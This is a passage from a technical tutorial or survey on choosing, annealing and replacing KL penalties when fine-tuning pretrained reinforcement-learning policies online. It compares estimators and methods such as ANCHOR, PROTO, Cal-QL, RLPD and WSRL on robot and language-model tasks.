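The last combination is common because GRPO, a popular method for training language models without a critic, uses it. Since the combination is stable, a developer may not notice the change of direction. In the three-action example at β = 5, the policy would take C 44% of the time when the developer expects 0.6%.

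Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward led to better final models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions with k1 in the reward, in relative terms. Llama's gains on the same tests were 16% and 4%. Smaller values of β gave better results with both methods. Since the reward came from an answer check, these runs contained no fixed reward model to exploit, and the study doesn't show which method better prevents such exploitation.

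In Tang and Munos's experiments, the practical difference depended on how far the model was from its reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, it stayed close to its reference throughout, and k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward for a given KL divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which served as a distant reference. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

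An early token changes the text the policy continues from, and so changes the divergence of every later token. A loss that treats each token separately leaves out this effect, even with a correct estimator for each token, just as policy regularisation leaves out later states. The full gradient multiplies ∇ln π for each token by the sum of k1 from that token to the end of the sequence. In the imitation experiment, whole-sequence gradients reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token version.

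*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* uses the divergence of later tokens to decide how much credit each token gets. Here k3 has another weakness, because it is never negative and so a sum of later k3 values always counts against a token. k1 can be positive or negative, so it can distinguish helpful departures from harmful ones within a group of answers. In the paper, k1 performed better and is the default.

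All these corrections assume that the policy being trained also produced the samples. Large training systems often save time by generating answers with a slightly older copy of the policy, and then none of the four combinations gives the exact gradient. Shah and colleagues tested copies up to 20 updates old. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty, and k1 in the reward again gave the better final models.

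Robot policies with normally distributed actions can avoid most of this trouble. If the reference is also normal, the divergence has an exact formula that the program can differentiate directly. If the divergence has no exact formula, the program can write the action as the policy's mean plus its standard deviation times random noise. Differentiating k1 through that expression includes the policy's effect on the action, so the gradient is correct on average. To do this, the program must be able to differentiate the reference's log-probability with respect to the action. If the program treats the sampled action as a constant, k1 in the loss again applies no penalty.

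## Setting the strength of the penalty and relaxing it

A single value of β rarely suits all of online training. When online training begins, the critic still has the errors it learned from the offline data, and there is too little new data to correct them. If β is small, the policy can move towards overestimated actions faster than the critic improves, and performance collapses. A large β prevents this collapse but also keeps the policy close to the behaviour that online training is meant to improve. Many methods therefore start with a strong penalty and then relax it.

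### Early collapse and slow improvement

Control experiments in *ANCHOR* show both problems on the same two tasks. In one, a simulated arm completes four jobs in a kitchen, and in the other, a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position. Pretrained policies then trained for 400,000 steps with a cloning penalty (the KL penalty from reference to policy). Setting this penalty's weight involves the same choice as setting β. In the results below, the early drop is the initial success rate minus the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

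| Weight on the penalty | Kitchen, early drop | Kitchen, final success | Pen, early drop | Pen, final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 10 throughout | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 1, falling to 0 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 10, falling to 0 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

The paper's pretrained kitchen policies succeed about 70% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, they lost nearly all of that success before recovering. A constant weight of 10 prevented most of the drop, but the policies finished worse than they had started. Lowering the weight from 10 to zero avoided both problems. In a maze task, however, the larger starting weight led to a bigger early drop and a lower final success rate than the smaller one. Each figure is an average of five runs, in which a separate penalty on the critic was also relaxed.

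The best weight also depends on the recorded data. Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Hopper policies with a penalty on the squared difference from recorded actions. A weight of zero worked well after pretraining on random movements, but caused an immediate collapse after pretraining on data from a moderately good policy. They found that a higher weight helped when the data was narrow or the policy was already close to expert level, while a lower weight helped when the data was broad or the policy still had much to learn.

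### Five ways to control the penalty

In the table, t is the number of online steps so far, D is the measured divergence from the reference, R is the return of the latest attempt, and R̄ is a moving average of returns.

| Control | Rule | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | β = β₀ | β₀ |
| Linear annealing | β = β₀ · max(1 − t/T, 0) | β₀ and the duration T |
| Target divergence | β ← max(0, β + η · (D − δ)) | the target δ and the step size η |
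| Measured return | β ← β + K_P · (R̄ − R_target) + K_D · max(0, R̄ − R), within fixed limits | the target return, two gains and the limits |
| Moving reference | reference ← ρ · policy + (1 − ρ) · reference | the rate ρ, and β |

The last rule averages the weights of the two networks, and the others leave the reference unchanged. A fixed β is the simplest choice, and BRAC's tests slightly favoured it. However, those tests used only recorded data, so they did not include a switch to online training.

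The effect of a fixed β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because the optimal policy depends on Q/β. Multiplying every reward by 10 and leaving β at 0.1 has the same effect as reducing β to 0.01.

### An annealing schedule over 80,000 steps

Suppose β falls linearly from 1 to zero over 80,000 steps, so that β = 1 − t/80,000 at step t. In the earlier grasp example, the reference uses the top, side and rim grasps with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the critic's values for them are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. The closed-form policy changes as follows.

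| Online step | β | Probability of the side grasp | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 20,000 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 60,000 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 72,000 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 76,000 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| 80,000 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

β falls at a constant rate, but the policy does most of its moving at the end. Nearly two thirds of the final divergence appears in the last 8,000 steps. A real policy lags behind this ideal one, since each update changes it only a little, and the critic's estimates change along the way. Even so, a run that looks stable at step 60,000 has hardly tested the critic yet.

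Now suppose a fixed critic wrongly values the rim grasp at 0.9. The rim grasp becomes the policy's most likely choice at about step 68,500, and by step 76,000 the policy uses it 78% of the time, so the schedule has only delayed the exploitation. Annealing the penalty to zero makes sense for a component that keeps learning, provided its errors shrink before the penalty does. For a component that stays fixed, the schedule should stop at a positive β.

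### ANCHOR on six robot tasks

*ANCHOR* linearly anneals the weight of the usual KL penalty from the policy to a stored copy of the pretrained policy. It computes the divergence exactly in the states the robot visits online and includes it only in the policy update. The critic keeps learning from new steps, so only the reference policy stays fixed.

ANCHOR pretrains with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a second penalty that lowers the critic's estimates for the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones. During practice, ANCHOR reduces this penalty from 5 to 1 in the kitchen tasks and removes it in the others.

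The six tasks involve a four-legged robot in a maze, the kitchen arm and the simulated hand. Each method had five runs of 400,000 online steps each, without replaying offline data. The table compares ANCHOR with WSRL, which gathers some experience with the pretrained policy before updating it, and Cal-QL, which makes CQL's value estimates less pessimistic.

| Task | Initial success, ANCHOR | Early drop, ANCHOR | Early drop, WSRL | Final success, ANCHOR | Final success, WSRL | Final success, Cal-QL |
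|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, varied routes recorded | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Maze, routes to chosen places recorded | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Kitchen, some complete recordings | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Kitchen, incomplete recordings only | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Opening a door | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
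| Turning a pen | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Mean | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.367 | 0.957 | 0.842 | 0.692 |

The benefit is clearest on the kitchen task, where WSRL lost almost all of its initial success and ANCHOR lost very little. On the door task, every method, including ANCHOR, fell to zero at some point. On the kitchen task with incomplete recordings, a method that discards the pretrained critic and trains a new one finished at 0.88, higher than ANCHOR.

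A few failed runs account for part of the gap in final success. WSRL's 0.80 on the door task has a standard error of 0.20, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The average score over the middle half of all runs is 0.993 for ANCHOR and 0.944 for WSRL.

Some of ANCHOR's own losses came later. Its average drop in the kitchen with incomplete recordings rises from 0.03 to 0.22 when measured over all 400,000 steps. In that kitchen, β had fallen to about 40% of its initial value by step 100,000 and reached zero around step 160,000. Annealing may therefore have postponed part of the collapse, but the standard error of 0.11 is large enough that one or two bad runs could also explain the higher average.

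The researchers also tuned ANCHOR more than the other methods. For each environment, they chose the best of 18 combinations: three values of β₀ (0.2, 0.4 and 1), three schedule durations (40,000, 80,000 and 160,000 steps) and two strengths of the critic's penalty. Most of the other methods ran with settings from existing WSRL code, plus some common changes for stability. With moderate changes to β₀ and the duration, ANCHOR still had reduced early drops and similar final performance. In a check with only two runs per setting, extending the schedule from 40,000 to 160,000 steps cut the early drop on the pen task from 0.35 to 0.18.

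### Which part of the method prevents the collapse

To isolate the effect of the annealed penalty, *ANCHOR* compares three versions of the method on three tasks. Without the KL penalty, performance collapsed early on all three. With β fixed at its initial value, the policy avoided most of the collapse but often improved less, especially when the pretrained policy was weak. The annealed version most consistently combined a small early drop with good final performance.

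In a separate test in the kitchen with incomplete recordings, where only the KL penalty changed, the early drop was 0.57 without the penalty and 0.03 with it. The researchers also trained a detector of unfamiliar states, set to flag 5% of recorded states. In the first 30,000 steps, it flagged 44% of the states visited with the KL penalty and 77% of those visited with an annealed cloning penalty, which had an early drop of 0.58. This fits the idea that reaching unfamiliar states leads to collapse, but it doesn't establish whether the unfamiliar states or the collapse came first.

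Restraining the critic was less successful. The researchers converted each critic's values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher values more probability, and then penalized the divergence between the pretrained critic and the current one. A larger penalty weight slowed the critic's changes but didn't prevent the collapse. The size of the critic's updates also didn't predict when a collapse would occur. Critic errors may still do harm, since even a slowly changing critic can be wrong about the actions that the policy is starting to use.

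Keeping part of CQL's penalty helped in one case, the kitchen task with incomplete recordings. Removing the penalty made the early drop larger, and keeping it at full strength lowered the final success rate.

### When there is little worth preserving

The value of staying near a pretrained policy depends on how good that policy is. Over 1,000 attempts, staying at a 70% success rate yields 300 fewer successes than a perfect policy would, and staying at 10% yields 900 fewer. A bound in *ANCHOR* is the sum of this shortfall, a term that grows with the square root of the permitted divergence, and whatever the learner loses after the penalty ends.

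The bound assumes that a small change in the policy causes a proportionally small change in occupancy, so it doesn't cover tasks in which one rare action leads to a long stretch of unfamiliar states. The bound also requires limited divergence in the states the pretrained policy would visit, whereas the penalty limits divergence in the states the robot visits online.

The experimental results are consistent with the general point. In runs that started from pretrained pen and kitchen policies of different quality, the KL penalty made a large difference to the early drop for the better policies and little difference for the weaker ones. Each condition had three runs.

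The penalty can preserve a route the robot already knows but doesn't help it find a new one, and three further tasks show these limits. In one kitchen task and relocate-binary, in which the hand must pick up an object and move it, the pretrained policies almost never succeeded, so the researchers set β₀ to zero. ANCHOR then did about as well as the best alternatives in the kitchen task, but no method made progress on relocate-binary. In antmaze-ultra-diverse, a larger maze, β fell from 1 to zero over the full 400,000 steps, yet the final policy was worse than the pretrained one. Keeping both β and CQL's penalty at full strength raised average success during training but did not significantly improve the final result.

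Annealing also worked with some policies whose exact KL divergence is hard to compute. For FQL and IFQL, two of the flow-based methods they tested, Islam and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the current and pretrained policies' actions, given the same random noise. They used the same starting weight and duration for all four tasks. With IFQL, final success on a humanoid maze task rose from 0.25 to 0.92, and the early drop shrank from 0.71 to 0.19. On ball dribbling, final success rose from 0.08 to 0.40, but the early drop did not improve. Final success did not improve on either FQL task.

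### Holding the divergence to a budget

A developer may find it easier to choose a permitted divergence than a β. The target rule raises β when the measured divergence is above the target δ and lowers it when the divergence is below δ. For example, with δ = 0.1 nats, η = 0.01 and a measured divergence of 0.3 nats, each update adds 0.002 to β. SPiRL's automatic adjustment, described earlier, has the same purpose.

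In the three-grasp example, a target of 0.1 nats leads to a β of about 0.30. If every reward were 10 times larger, the rule would settle on a β of about 3.0 and the policy would be the same. With a fixed target, the policy therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

The rule does not account for errors in the critic's estimates. With correct estimates, the 0.1-nat budget raises the expected value from 0.59 to 0.66. If the critic wrongly values the rim grasp at 0.9, the same budget lets the policy use that grasp 21% of the time, and the expected value falls to 0.55. The budget limits the loss, but the developer still has to decide how much divergence the critic's accuracy justifies. As discussed earlier, Kwa and colleagues also argue that, once exploitation has begun, a policy can make its rare exploits more extreme without using more divergence.

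*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a target to flow policies. Its method, TRQAM, starts with a flow policy cloned from recordings and keeps a frozen copy as the reference. It adds learned corrections to the steps that turn noise into an action. A critic, which keeps learning, guides these corrections towards actions with higher estimated values.

As in BDPO, the method measures divergence over the whole path from noise to action. If u is the correction at each moment of the path, then

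D_KL(path) = E[ (1/(2β)) · ∫ ‖u‖² dτ ]

where τ runs from 0 to 1 along the path. The program can estimate this from the difference between the current and frozen flow networks, which it already computes for the policy update. It then smooths the estimate and adjusts β.

An ordinary penalty uses β only to weight a term in the policy's loss, and a strong signal from the critic can temporarily outweigh that term. TRQAM also uses β to scale the corrections inside the sampling process, so a larger β makes the same u move the path less. Dong and colleagues tested both methods on Mandlekar and colleagues' can task and on a simpler lifting task, with a budget of 0.1 nats. The divergence stayed close to the budget with TRQAM, but with the loss penalty it drifted well above the budget and success fell.

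TRQAM builds on QAM, which corresponds to a constant β of 1. On the can task, QAM's training loss grew beyond 10²⁰ and its success rate fell from over 80% to almost zero, while TRQAM remained stable. Adjusting β through a loss penalty also prevented the collapse, so adapting β itself provides some of the benefit.

On 50 OGBench tasks with eight runs each, the average success rate after a million offline updates was 68% for TRQAM, 46% for the best alternative and 35% for QAM. TRQAM stayed ahead during the next 500,000 steps of online training. In tests of budgets between 0.5 and 4 nats on four tasks, smaller budgets worked best. One group of puzzle tasks benefited from larger budgets, so the budget still needs tuning.

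To explain why a fixed β is fragile, Dong and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of critic errors. In the notation used here, if no estimate is wrong by more than e, the total variation between the policy for the learned critic and the policy for the true one is at most

½ · ( exp(2e/β) − 1 )

They describe this as exponential amplification, but total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information once e/β is above about 0.55. With only two actions, the largest total variation is tanh(e/(2β)). For e = 0.1, that is 0.05 at β = 1, 0.46 at β = 0.1 and almost 1 at β = 0.01. The effect of a small error therefore grows quickly as β falls, then levels off when the policy has switched completely to the wrong action.

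### Reacting to the measured return

The earlier method of Zhao and colleagues adjusts its weight according to how well the robot performs. The first part of the rule lowers the weight while the average return is below the target, so that a poor policy can change more freely. The second part raises the weight when the latest return falls below the average, since that drop may be the start of a collapse.

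In the conference version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues set K_P to 0.00003 and K_D to 0.0001, and limit the weight to between 0 and 0.4. The target is 1, the normalised return of an expert. If the average return is 0.5, the K_P term lowers the weight by 0.000015 per update, so the latest return must fall more than 0.15 below the average before the weight rises. The required drop is larger when the average return is further below the target.

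The researchers tuned these constants on two Hopper datasets and used them for 12 combinations of robot and dataset. The adaptive version did slightly worse than a hand-chosen weight on only two of the 12. On four tasks for a simulated hand, performance collapsed immediately without the penalty. The adaptive version prevented this, but the researchers had to multiply the starting weight and both constants by 20.

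The rule needs a target return, which a developer may not know. Zhao and colleagues also tried setting the target to the highest possible reward per step multiplied by the length of an attempt. This worked about as well in most cases, but it made the weight fall faster, and training on one Hopper dataset became less stable.

The return must also come from the true objective. If a fixed reward model supplies it, a policy that exploits the model's errors appears to be succeeding. Its average score approaches the target without a sudden drop, so the rule keeps relaxing the penalty or leaves it unchanged.

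### Letting the reference move

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *PROTO*, relax the penalty by moving the reference. In its basic form, each round takes the policy from the previous round as the new reference. If every round finds the best penalised policy for the current critic estimates, the result after k rounds is

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( (Q₀(a) + Q₁(a) + … + Q_{k−1}(a)) / β )

where π₀ is the pretrained policy. If the estimates never change, ten rounds with β = 1 give the same policy as one fixed reference with β = 0.1. In the grasp example, the probability of the side grasp would rise from 0.2 to 0.68, even though each round has a strong penalty.

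The sum also explains the method's main theoretical advantage, which is that critic errors in opposite directions can partly cancel across rounds. Li and colleagues give a bound on the shortfall that depends on the average error over all rounds, and they note that this average may approach zero. But a fixed critic repeats the same error in every round, so the average never shrinks and the policy moves steadily towards the action the critic overestimates.

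The bound's second term falls in proportion to 1/k. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, this term alone exceeds the largest possible value until about round 400, so the theorem guarantees little about the first steps after the switch.

In practice, PROTO moves the reference policy slowly and also anneals the penalty coefficient β. For the maze and hand tasks, the averaging rate ρ is 0.00005, so the pretrained policy's share of the averaged weights halves about every 14,000 updates. For simulated walking and running, ρ is 0.005 and the share halves about every 140 updates. β falls linearly, reaching a tenth of its starting value after a million steps. The penalty enters both the policy update and the critic's target.

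On D4RL tasks, PROTO performed better overall than a version with a frozen reference and the same annealing. In the mazes, PROTO's success rates were similar to those of other methods, but its robots reached the goal in fewer steps. Halving or doubling ρ made little difference. All these runs could use the offline dataset during online training, which may have protected them from an early collapse.

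*ANCHOR* includes a version of PROTO without offline replay. On one maze task, the moving reference did as well as the fixed one, with a final success rate of 0.97 and an early drop of 0.07. On the pen task, the moving reference had an early drop of 0.46 and a final success rate of 0.95, compared with 0.14 and 1.00 for the fixed one. The moving reference may not be the only cause of the difference on the pen task, because the two methods also differ in whether the penalty enters the critic's target.

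A moving reference works better when the critic keeps learning and the pretrained policy needs a lot of improvement. If the pretrained policy is good and losing it would be a serious problem, a fixed reference is safer for the early steps.

### Choosing and adjusting β in practice

Setting the penalty's strength starts with measuring the pretrained policy's return. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 86%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with twenty attempts and about 3.5 with a hundred. If the policy almost never succeeds, the developer has little reason to keep online training near it. A small or zero β is then reasonable if the critic can learn from new data, but the developer may still need the penalty to limit how far the policy exploits errors in a fixed component.

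If the pretrained policy is useful, β can start at a value based on the size of the component's errors. With two actions and errors of at most e, setting β to 5e means the errors can shift either action's probability by at most tanh(0.1), or about 10 percentage points. If a can-task critic is usually within 0.05 of the measured return, β would start near 0.25. This is only a starting point because a few errors may be much larger than usual, especially for rare actions. Short trials at about a third of this value and at three times it will show how sensitive the task is to β.

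During training, the developer should log three quantities at regular intervals:

- the KL divergence from the reference, both as an average per state and as a total per attempt;
- the true return, from separate test attempts with the current policy;
- the component's error on data that the current policy has just collected.

The earlier checks for exploitation measure the component's error. If the reference policy changes during training, logging the current policy's divergence from the original pretrained policy is also useful.

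| Divergence | True return | Error on fresh data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising quickly | Falling | Rising | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and use a larger β |
| Rising | Steady or improving | Rising | Stop annealing, and raise β if the error keeps growing |
| Rising | Improving | Low and steady | Continue with the schedule |
| Close to zero | Flat | Low | Reduce β, or anneal it sooner |
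| Close to zero | Poor | High | Replace the reference or correct the component |
| Rising | Flat | Low | Check exploration and the learning rate before changing β |

In the fifth row, a larger β would only hold the policy closer to a reference on which the component is already inaccurate. The case in the second row is easy to miss because the return still looks good. In the grasp schedule, most of the movement happened in the last tenth, so an error that is growing at step 60,000 may not affect the return until step 70,000.

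A developer who anneals β should therefore save a checkpoint before each large reduction and wait for enough test attempts to detect a fall in the return. If the component is fixed and its error begins to rise at some β, the last value before the rise is a sensible lower limit. Going below it requires better data for the component or a component that can learn from the new steps.

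## Updating the fixed part or replaying old data instead

A KL penalty limits the harm a faulty component can do but does not correct the fault. If the component can keep learning during online training, a developer can correct it and then loosen the penalty. Online training supplies much of the data needed, since each new step includes a reward and a next state, which are enough to train a critic or a dynamics model. A skill decoder can learn through the critic, as in *Skill-Critic*, but a reward model usually needs new human judgements.

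### A floor under pessimistic values

Offline methods such as CQL keep the critic's estimates low for unfamiliar actions. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found that this can make the policy worse when practice begins. Suppose the pretrained policy's usual grasp has a true value of 0.7, but the critic puts it at 0.1. The arm then tries a worse grasp that succeeds 30% of the time, and the critic correctly learns a value of 0.3. The worse grasp now has the higher estimate, so training moves the policy towards it. When Nakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned a CQL policy, its success rate dropped at the switch to practice and recovered only as the estimates rose to the scale of the true values.

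CQL's penalty on the critic is proportional to

E[ Q(s, a_π) ] − E[ Q(s, a_data) ]

where a_π is an action from the policy and a_data a recorded one. Cal-QL replaces the first term with E[ max( Q(s, a_π), V_μ(s) ) ]. Here V_μ(s) is the return of the recorded behaviour from state s, which a program can compute by adding up the recorded rewards. Once an estimate falls below V_μ(s), the penalty stops pushing it down. If the recorded behaviour succeeds half the time, the usual grasp keeps an estimate of about 0.5 or more, and the 30% grasp no longer looks better. A grasp that succeeds 60% of the time still might.

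Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on 11 simulated tasks with six runs each. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is an offline method that trains its critic only on recorded actions. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score, averaged over practice, on a scale from 0 (no shortfall) to 1.

| Method | Average score before practice | Average score after | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
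| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

On the pen task, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. The floor helps most when the recordings lack variety. In a maze where every recording followed the same route, CQL's performance dropped and did not recover, but Cal-QL improved without a drop. When the routes varied, the two performed alike because CQL's estimates were already above the floor.

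Cal-QL is a one-line change to CQL, but it needs the recorded returns or a model of them. In these experiments it also kept the offline dataset in its training batches. It is suited to a critic whose estimates are too low, a problem that keeping the policy near the offline data does not fix.

### Replaying the recordings from the start

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which skips pretraining and starts with a randomly initialized policy and critic. It takes half of every training batch from the offline dataset and half from new experience.

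The equal split matters most when the dataset is large. With a million recorded steps and 10,000 new ones in a single buffer, only 1% of each batch would be new. RLPD raises that to 50%, so it draws each new step 100 times as often as each old one. When Ball and colleagues simply loaded a large set of mediocre recordings into the buffer, the policy improved at first but then lagged behind. The exact proportion mattered little in their tests.

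Replay alone did not prevent overestimation, and on complex tasks the critic's values sometimes diverged. RLPD therefore adds layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the critic so that their overall size stays fixed. If w is the vector of weights in the critic's last layer, then, up to a constant,

|Q(s,a)| ≤ ‖w‖

for every action, familiar or not. An unfamiliar action can no longer receive an estimate far above those in the data, yet the policy remains free to try it. In one test, Ball and colleagues kept only the 22 human demonstrations from a set of 500 recordings for each of three hand tasks. RLPD still beat earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three.

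Across 21 tasks, with ten runs each, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method in each group of tasks, even though those methods used pretraining. It solved all six maze tasks in less than a third of the steps that earlier methods used. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm.

RLPD starts without a pretrained policy, so it behaves incompetently at first and typically needed about 10,000 steps to catch up with pretrained policies. In the can task that would be 25 full-length attempts, which are harmless in simulation but could damage a real arm. Nakamoto and colleagues gave Cal-QL the same layer normalisation, group of critics and 20 updates per step as RLPD. Cal-QL then generally matched or beat RLPD's final performance and had less regret during training, though with only three runs per task. Training from scratch with replayed data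 is therefore most attractive when the pretrained policy is poor, which agrees with the rule of Li, Ni and colleagues on when to rely on the dataset.

### Warming up without the old data

When the dataset is no longer available, neither method works as designed. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested continued training without the dataset on a kitchen task. With CQL and IQL, success fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL recovered but hardly improved on its pretrained policy.

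To find the cause, they varied the share of offline data in each batch from 0% to 25%. The smaller the share, the more the critic's error on the offline data grew, and its value estimates for that data diverged. Its error on new steps stayed small throughout, so a developer who logged only the training loss would have missed the problem.

Zhou and colleagues call the mechanism a "downward spiral". The first online steps lead to states where the policy's next action is unfamiliar, and pessimistic pretraining has given such actions low values. Suppose the true value of the next state is 0.7 but the critic estimates 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the current action is 0.099. That low value enters the targets for earlier steps, and CQL's penalty, if still active, further lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. The policy loses its skill before the estimates recover.

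Their remedy, WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), has three steps:

1. Load the pretrained policy and critic.
2. Run the policy for 5,000 steps without updating anything, and store the results.
3. Train both with soft actor-critic on the stored and new steps, with ten critics, layer normalisation and four updates per step.

When updates begin, the buffer already contains evidence of how well the pretrained policy does in the states it visits, so the critic can rescale its estimates on familiar states. WSRL drops the pessimism and uses no KL penalty. In seven tasks it learned faster and reached higher final performance than the other methods that don't keep old data, except on the hand tasks, where one competitor did equally well. It also generally matched or beat Cal-QL and RLPD when they kept the dataset.

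Omitting the warm-up made results worse or much more variable in three environments. Filling the buffer with recorded steps also worked less well than filling it with the same number of fresh ones. These results support the idea that the critic needs data from states the policy itself visits.

The preprint *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) also includes a test in which a real robot arm inserts a pegged block into a frame. The offline dataset had about 17,000 steps from an earlier training run. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of WSRL, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. SERL had the same offline data but still failed every attempt after 50 minutes, often stalling in positions outside that data. This is only one task, but the difference is too large to be due to chance variation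 between attempts.

WSRL's warm-up does not fully prevent early drops in performance. In *ANCHOR*'s comparison, its average early drop was about three times as large as with the annealed KL penalty. WSRL is a good choice when the old data is gone and failed attempts do little harm. If each failure does serious harm, the evidence favours the penalty, at least early in online training.

### Starting with a new critic

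RLPD's results raise the question of whether a pretrained critic is useful even when the policy is good. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* compares runs that start from the same cloned policy with either a pretrained or a randomly initialized critic. The six tasks include the can task and three from OGBench. Pretraining used 10 to 100 demonstrations, every setting had three runs, and half of each online batch came from offline data.

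The pretrained critic gave little or no benefit, and in several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped at first, the randomly initialized critic caught up. Results were similar with 20 updates per step and with RLPD as the training algorithm.

The paper's explanation is that pretraining estimates values for the pretrained policy, while practice requires values for the improved one. To test this, the researchers built a cloned policy with a success rate near 100% and pretrained its critic until the critic stopped changing. It still ranked actions differently from the critics of fully trained agents. Three attempts to push the offline critic towards better actions did not close the gap.

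The data may be part of the reason too, because the demonstrations for the can task and its two companion tasks contain only successes, so a critic has no failures to learn from. In addition, the main algorithm, EXPO, chooses among actions that the cloned policy proposes and slightly edited versions of them, so even a random critic can't move the robot far from familiar behaviour.

The proposed alternative, IPE (initialization via policy ensemble), trains several extra policies on the same demonstrations. Before practice begins, it runs all of them and stores the attempts, which include more varied actions than one policy would produce. On average, IPE performed 1.26 times as well as ordinary critic pretraining. With the number of attempts held constant, more policies generally worked better, and five was the best number tested. IPE needed 20 to 200 extra attempts per task.

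Other experiments are less favourable to a random critic. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding one often disrupts the policy early on. Its method, OPT, freezes the policy while a new critic trains on both the recordings and fresh attempts, then trains the policy using a weighted average of the old and new critics. Adding OPT to two existing methods raised D4RL scores by an average of 30%. Zhou and colleagues found that a pretrained critic sped up learning in mazes, where the recordings cover many routes, but brought no extra benefit in some other domains. A critic trained on both good and bad outcomes is therefore more likely to be worth keeping than one trained on a few successful demonstrations.

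Refitting the old critic without pessimism is riskier than it sounds. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, tried this with two standard algorithms. Performance fell sharply and did not recover, because the refitted critic gave some unlikely actions higher values than the policy's preferred ones. For soft actor-critic, their correction takes the policy's most likely action, â, as an anchor and caps the value of every other action:

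Q(s,a) ≤ Q(s,â) − α · ln( π(â|s) / π(a|s) )

where α is the weight of the entropy bonus. Take the grasp probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a value of 0.6 for the top grasp and α = 0.1. The caps are then 0.47 for the side grasp and 0.41 for the rim grasp. A mistaken 0.9 for the rim grasp drops to 0.41, but a correct 0.8 for the side grasp drops to 0.47, and practice has to raise it again. The cap resembles a KL penalty in this respect, since it disfavours rare actions whether or not they are good. Luo and colleagues also constrain the policy during fine-tuning, so they combine a repaired critic with a restriction on the policy.

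### Updating a dynamics model on the robot

Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, pretrained a dynamics model on 120 to 216 recorded attempts per task by a real robot arm. The arm plans by simulating many action sequences in the model and choosing those with the highest predicted return. The model then trains on the results, with each batch half old data and half new. The success rates below are percentages, averaged over two runs with 18 test attempts each.

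| Task | Before practice | After 20 practice attempts | Ordinary fine-tuning, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 72 | 89 | 78 |
| Pick up an object | 0 | 50 | 28 |
| Put a pot in a sink | 11 | 78 | 61 |
| Pick, with new distracting objects | 22 | 67 | not reported |
| Pick an object of a new colour | 0 | 0 | not reported |

The last row shows a limit of learning from practice. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the arm never succeeded with the new colour, so the model could not learn from the new data what success required.

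Training on more varied recordings raised the success rate before practice. On the reaching task, a model trained on 100 attempts by a noisy cloned policy started with a 0% success rate. Adding 20 exploratory attempts from an earlier agent to the training data raised the starting rate to 72%. After 20 practice attempts, both versions reached 89%.

*VLAW* and *WoVR* apply the same principle to much larger video models. Updating the model requires computation and real trials, but no human labelling, because the robot's sensors supply the next state. Updating is preferable to a penalty when the new task requires movements that the old model predicts badly, because a penalty would keep the policy away from those movements.

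### Retraining a reward model

Retraining a reward model takes more human work. A developer samples pairs of answers from the current policy, asks people which they prefer, adds these comparisons to the old ones and refits the reward model. The policy then trains against the new reward model until its outputs have shifted again.

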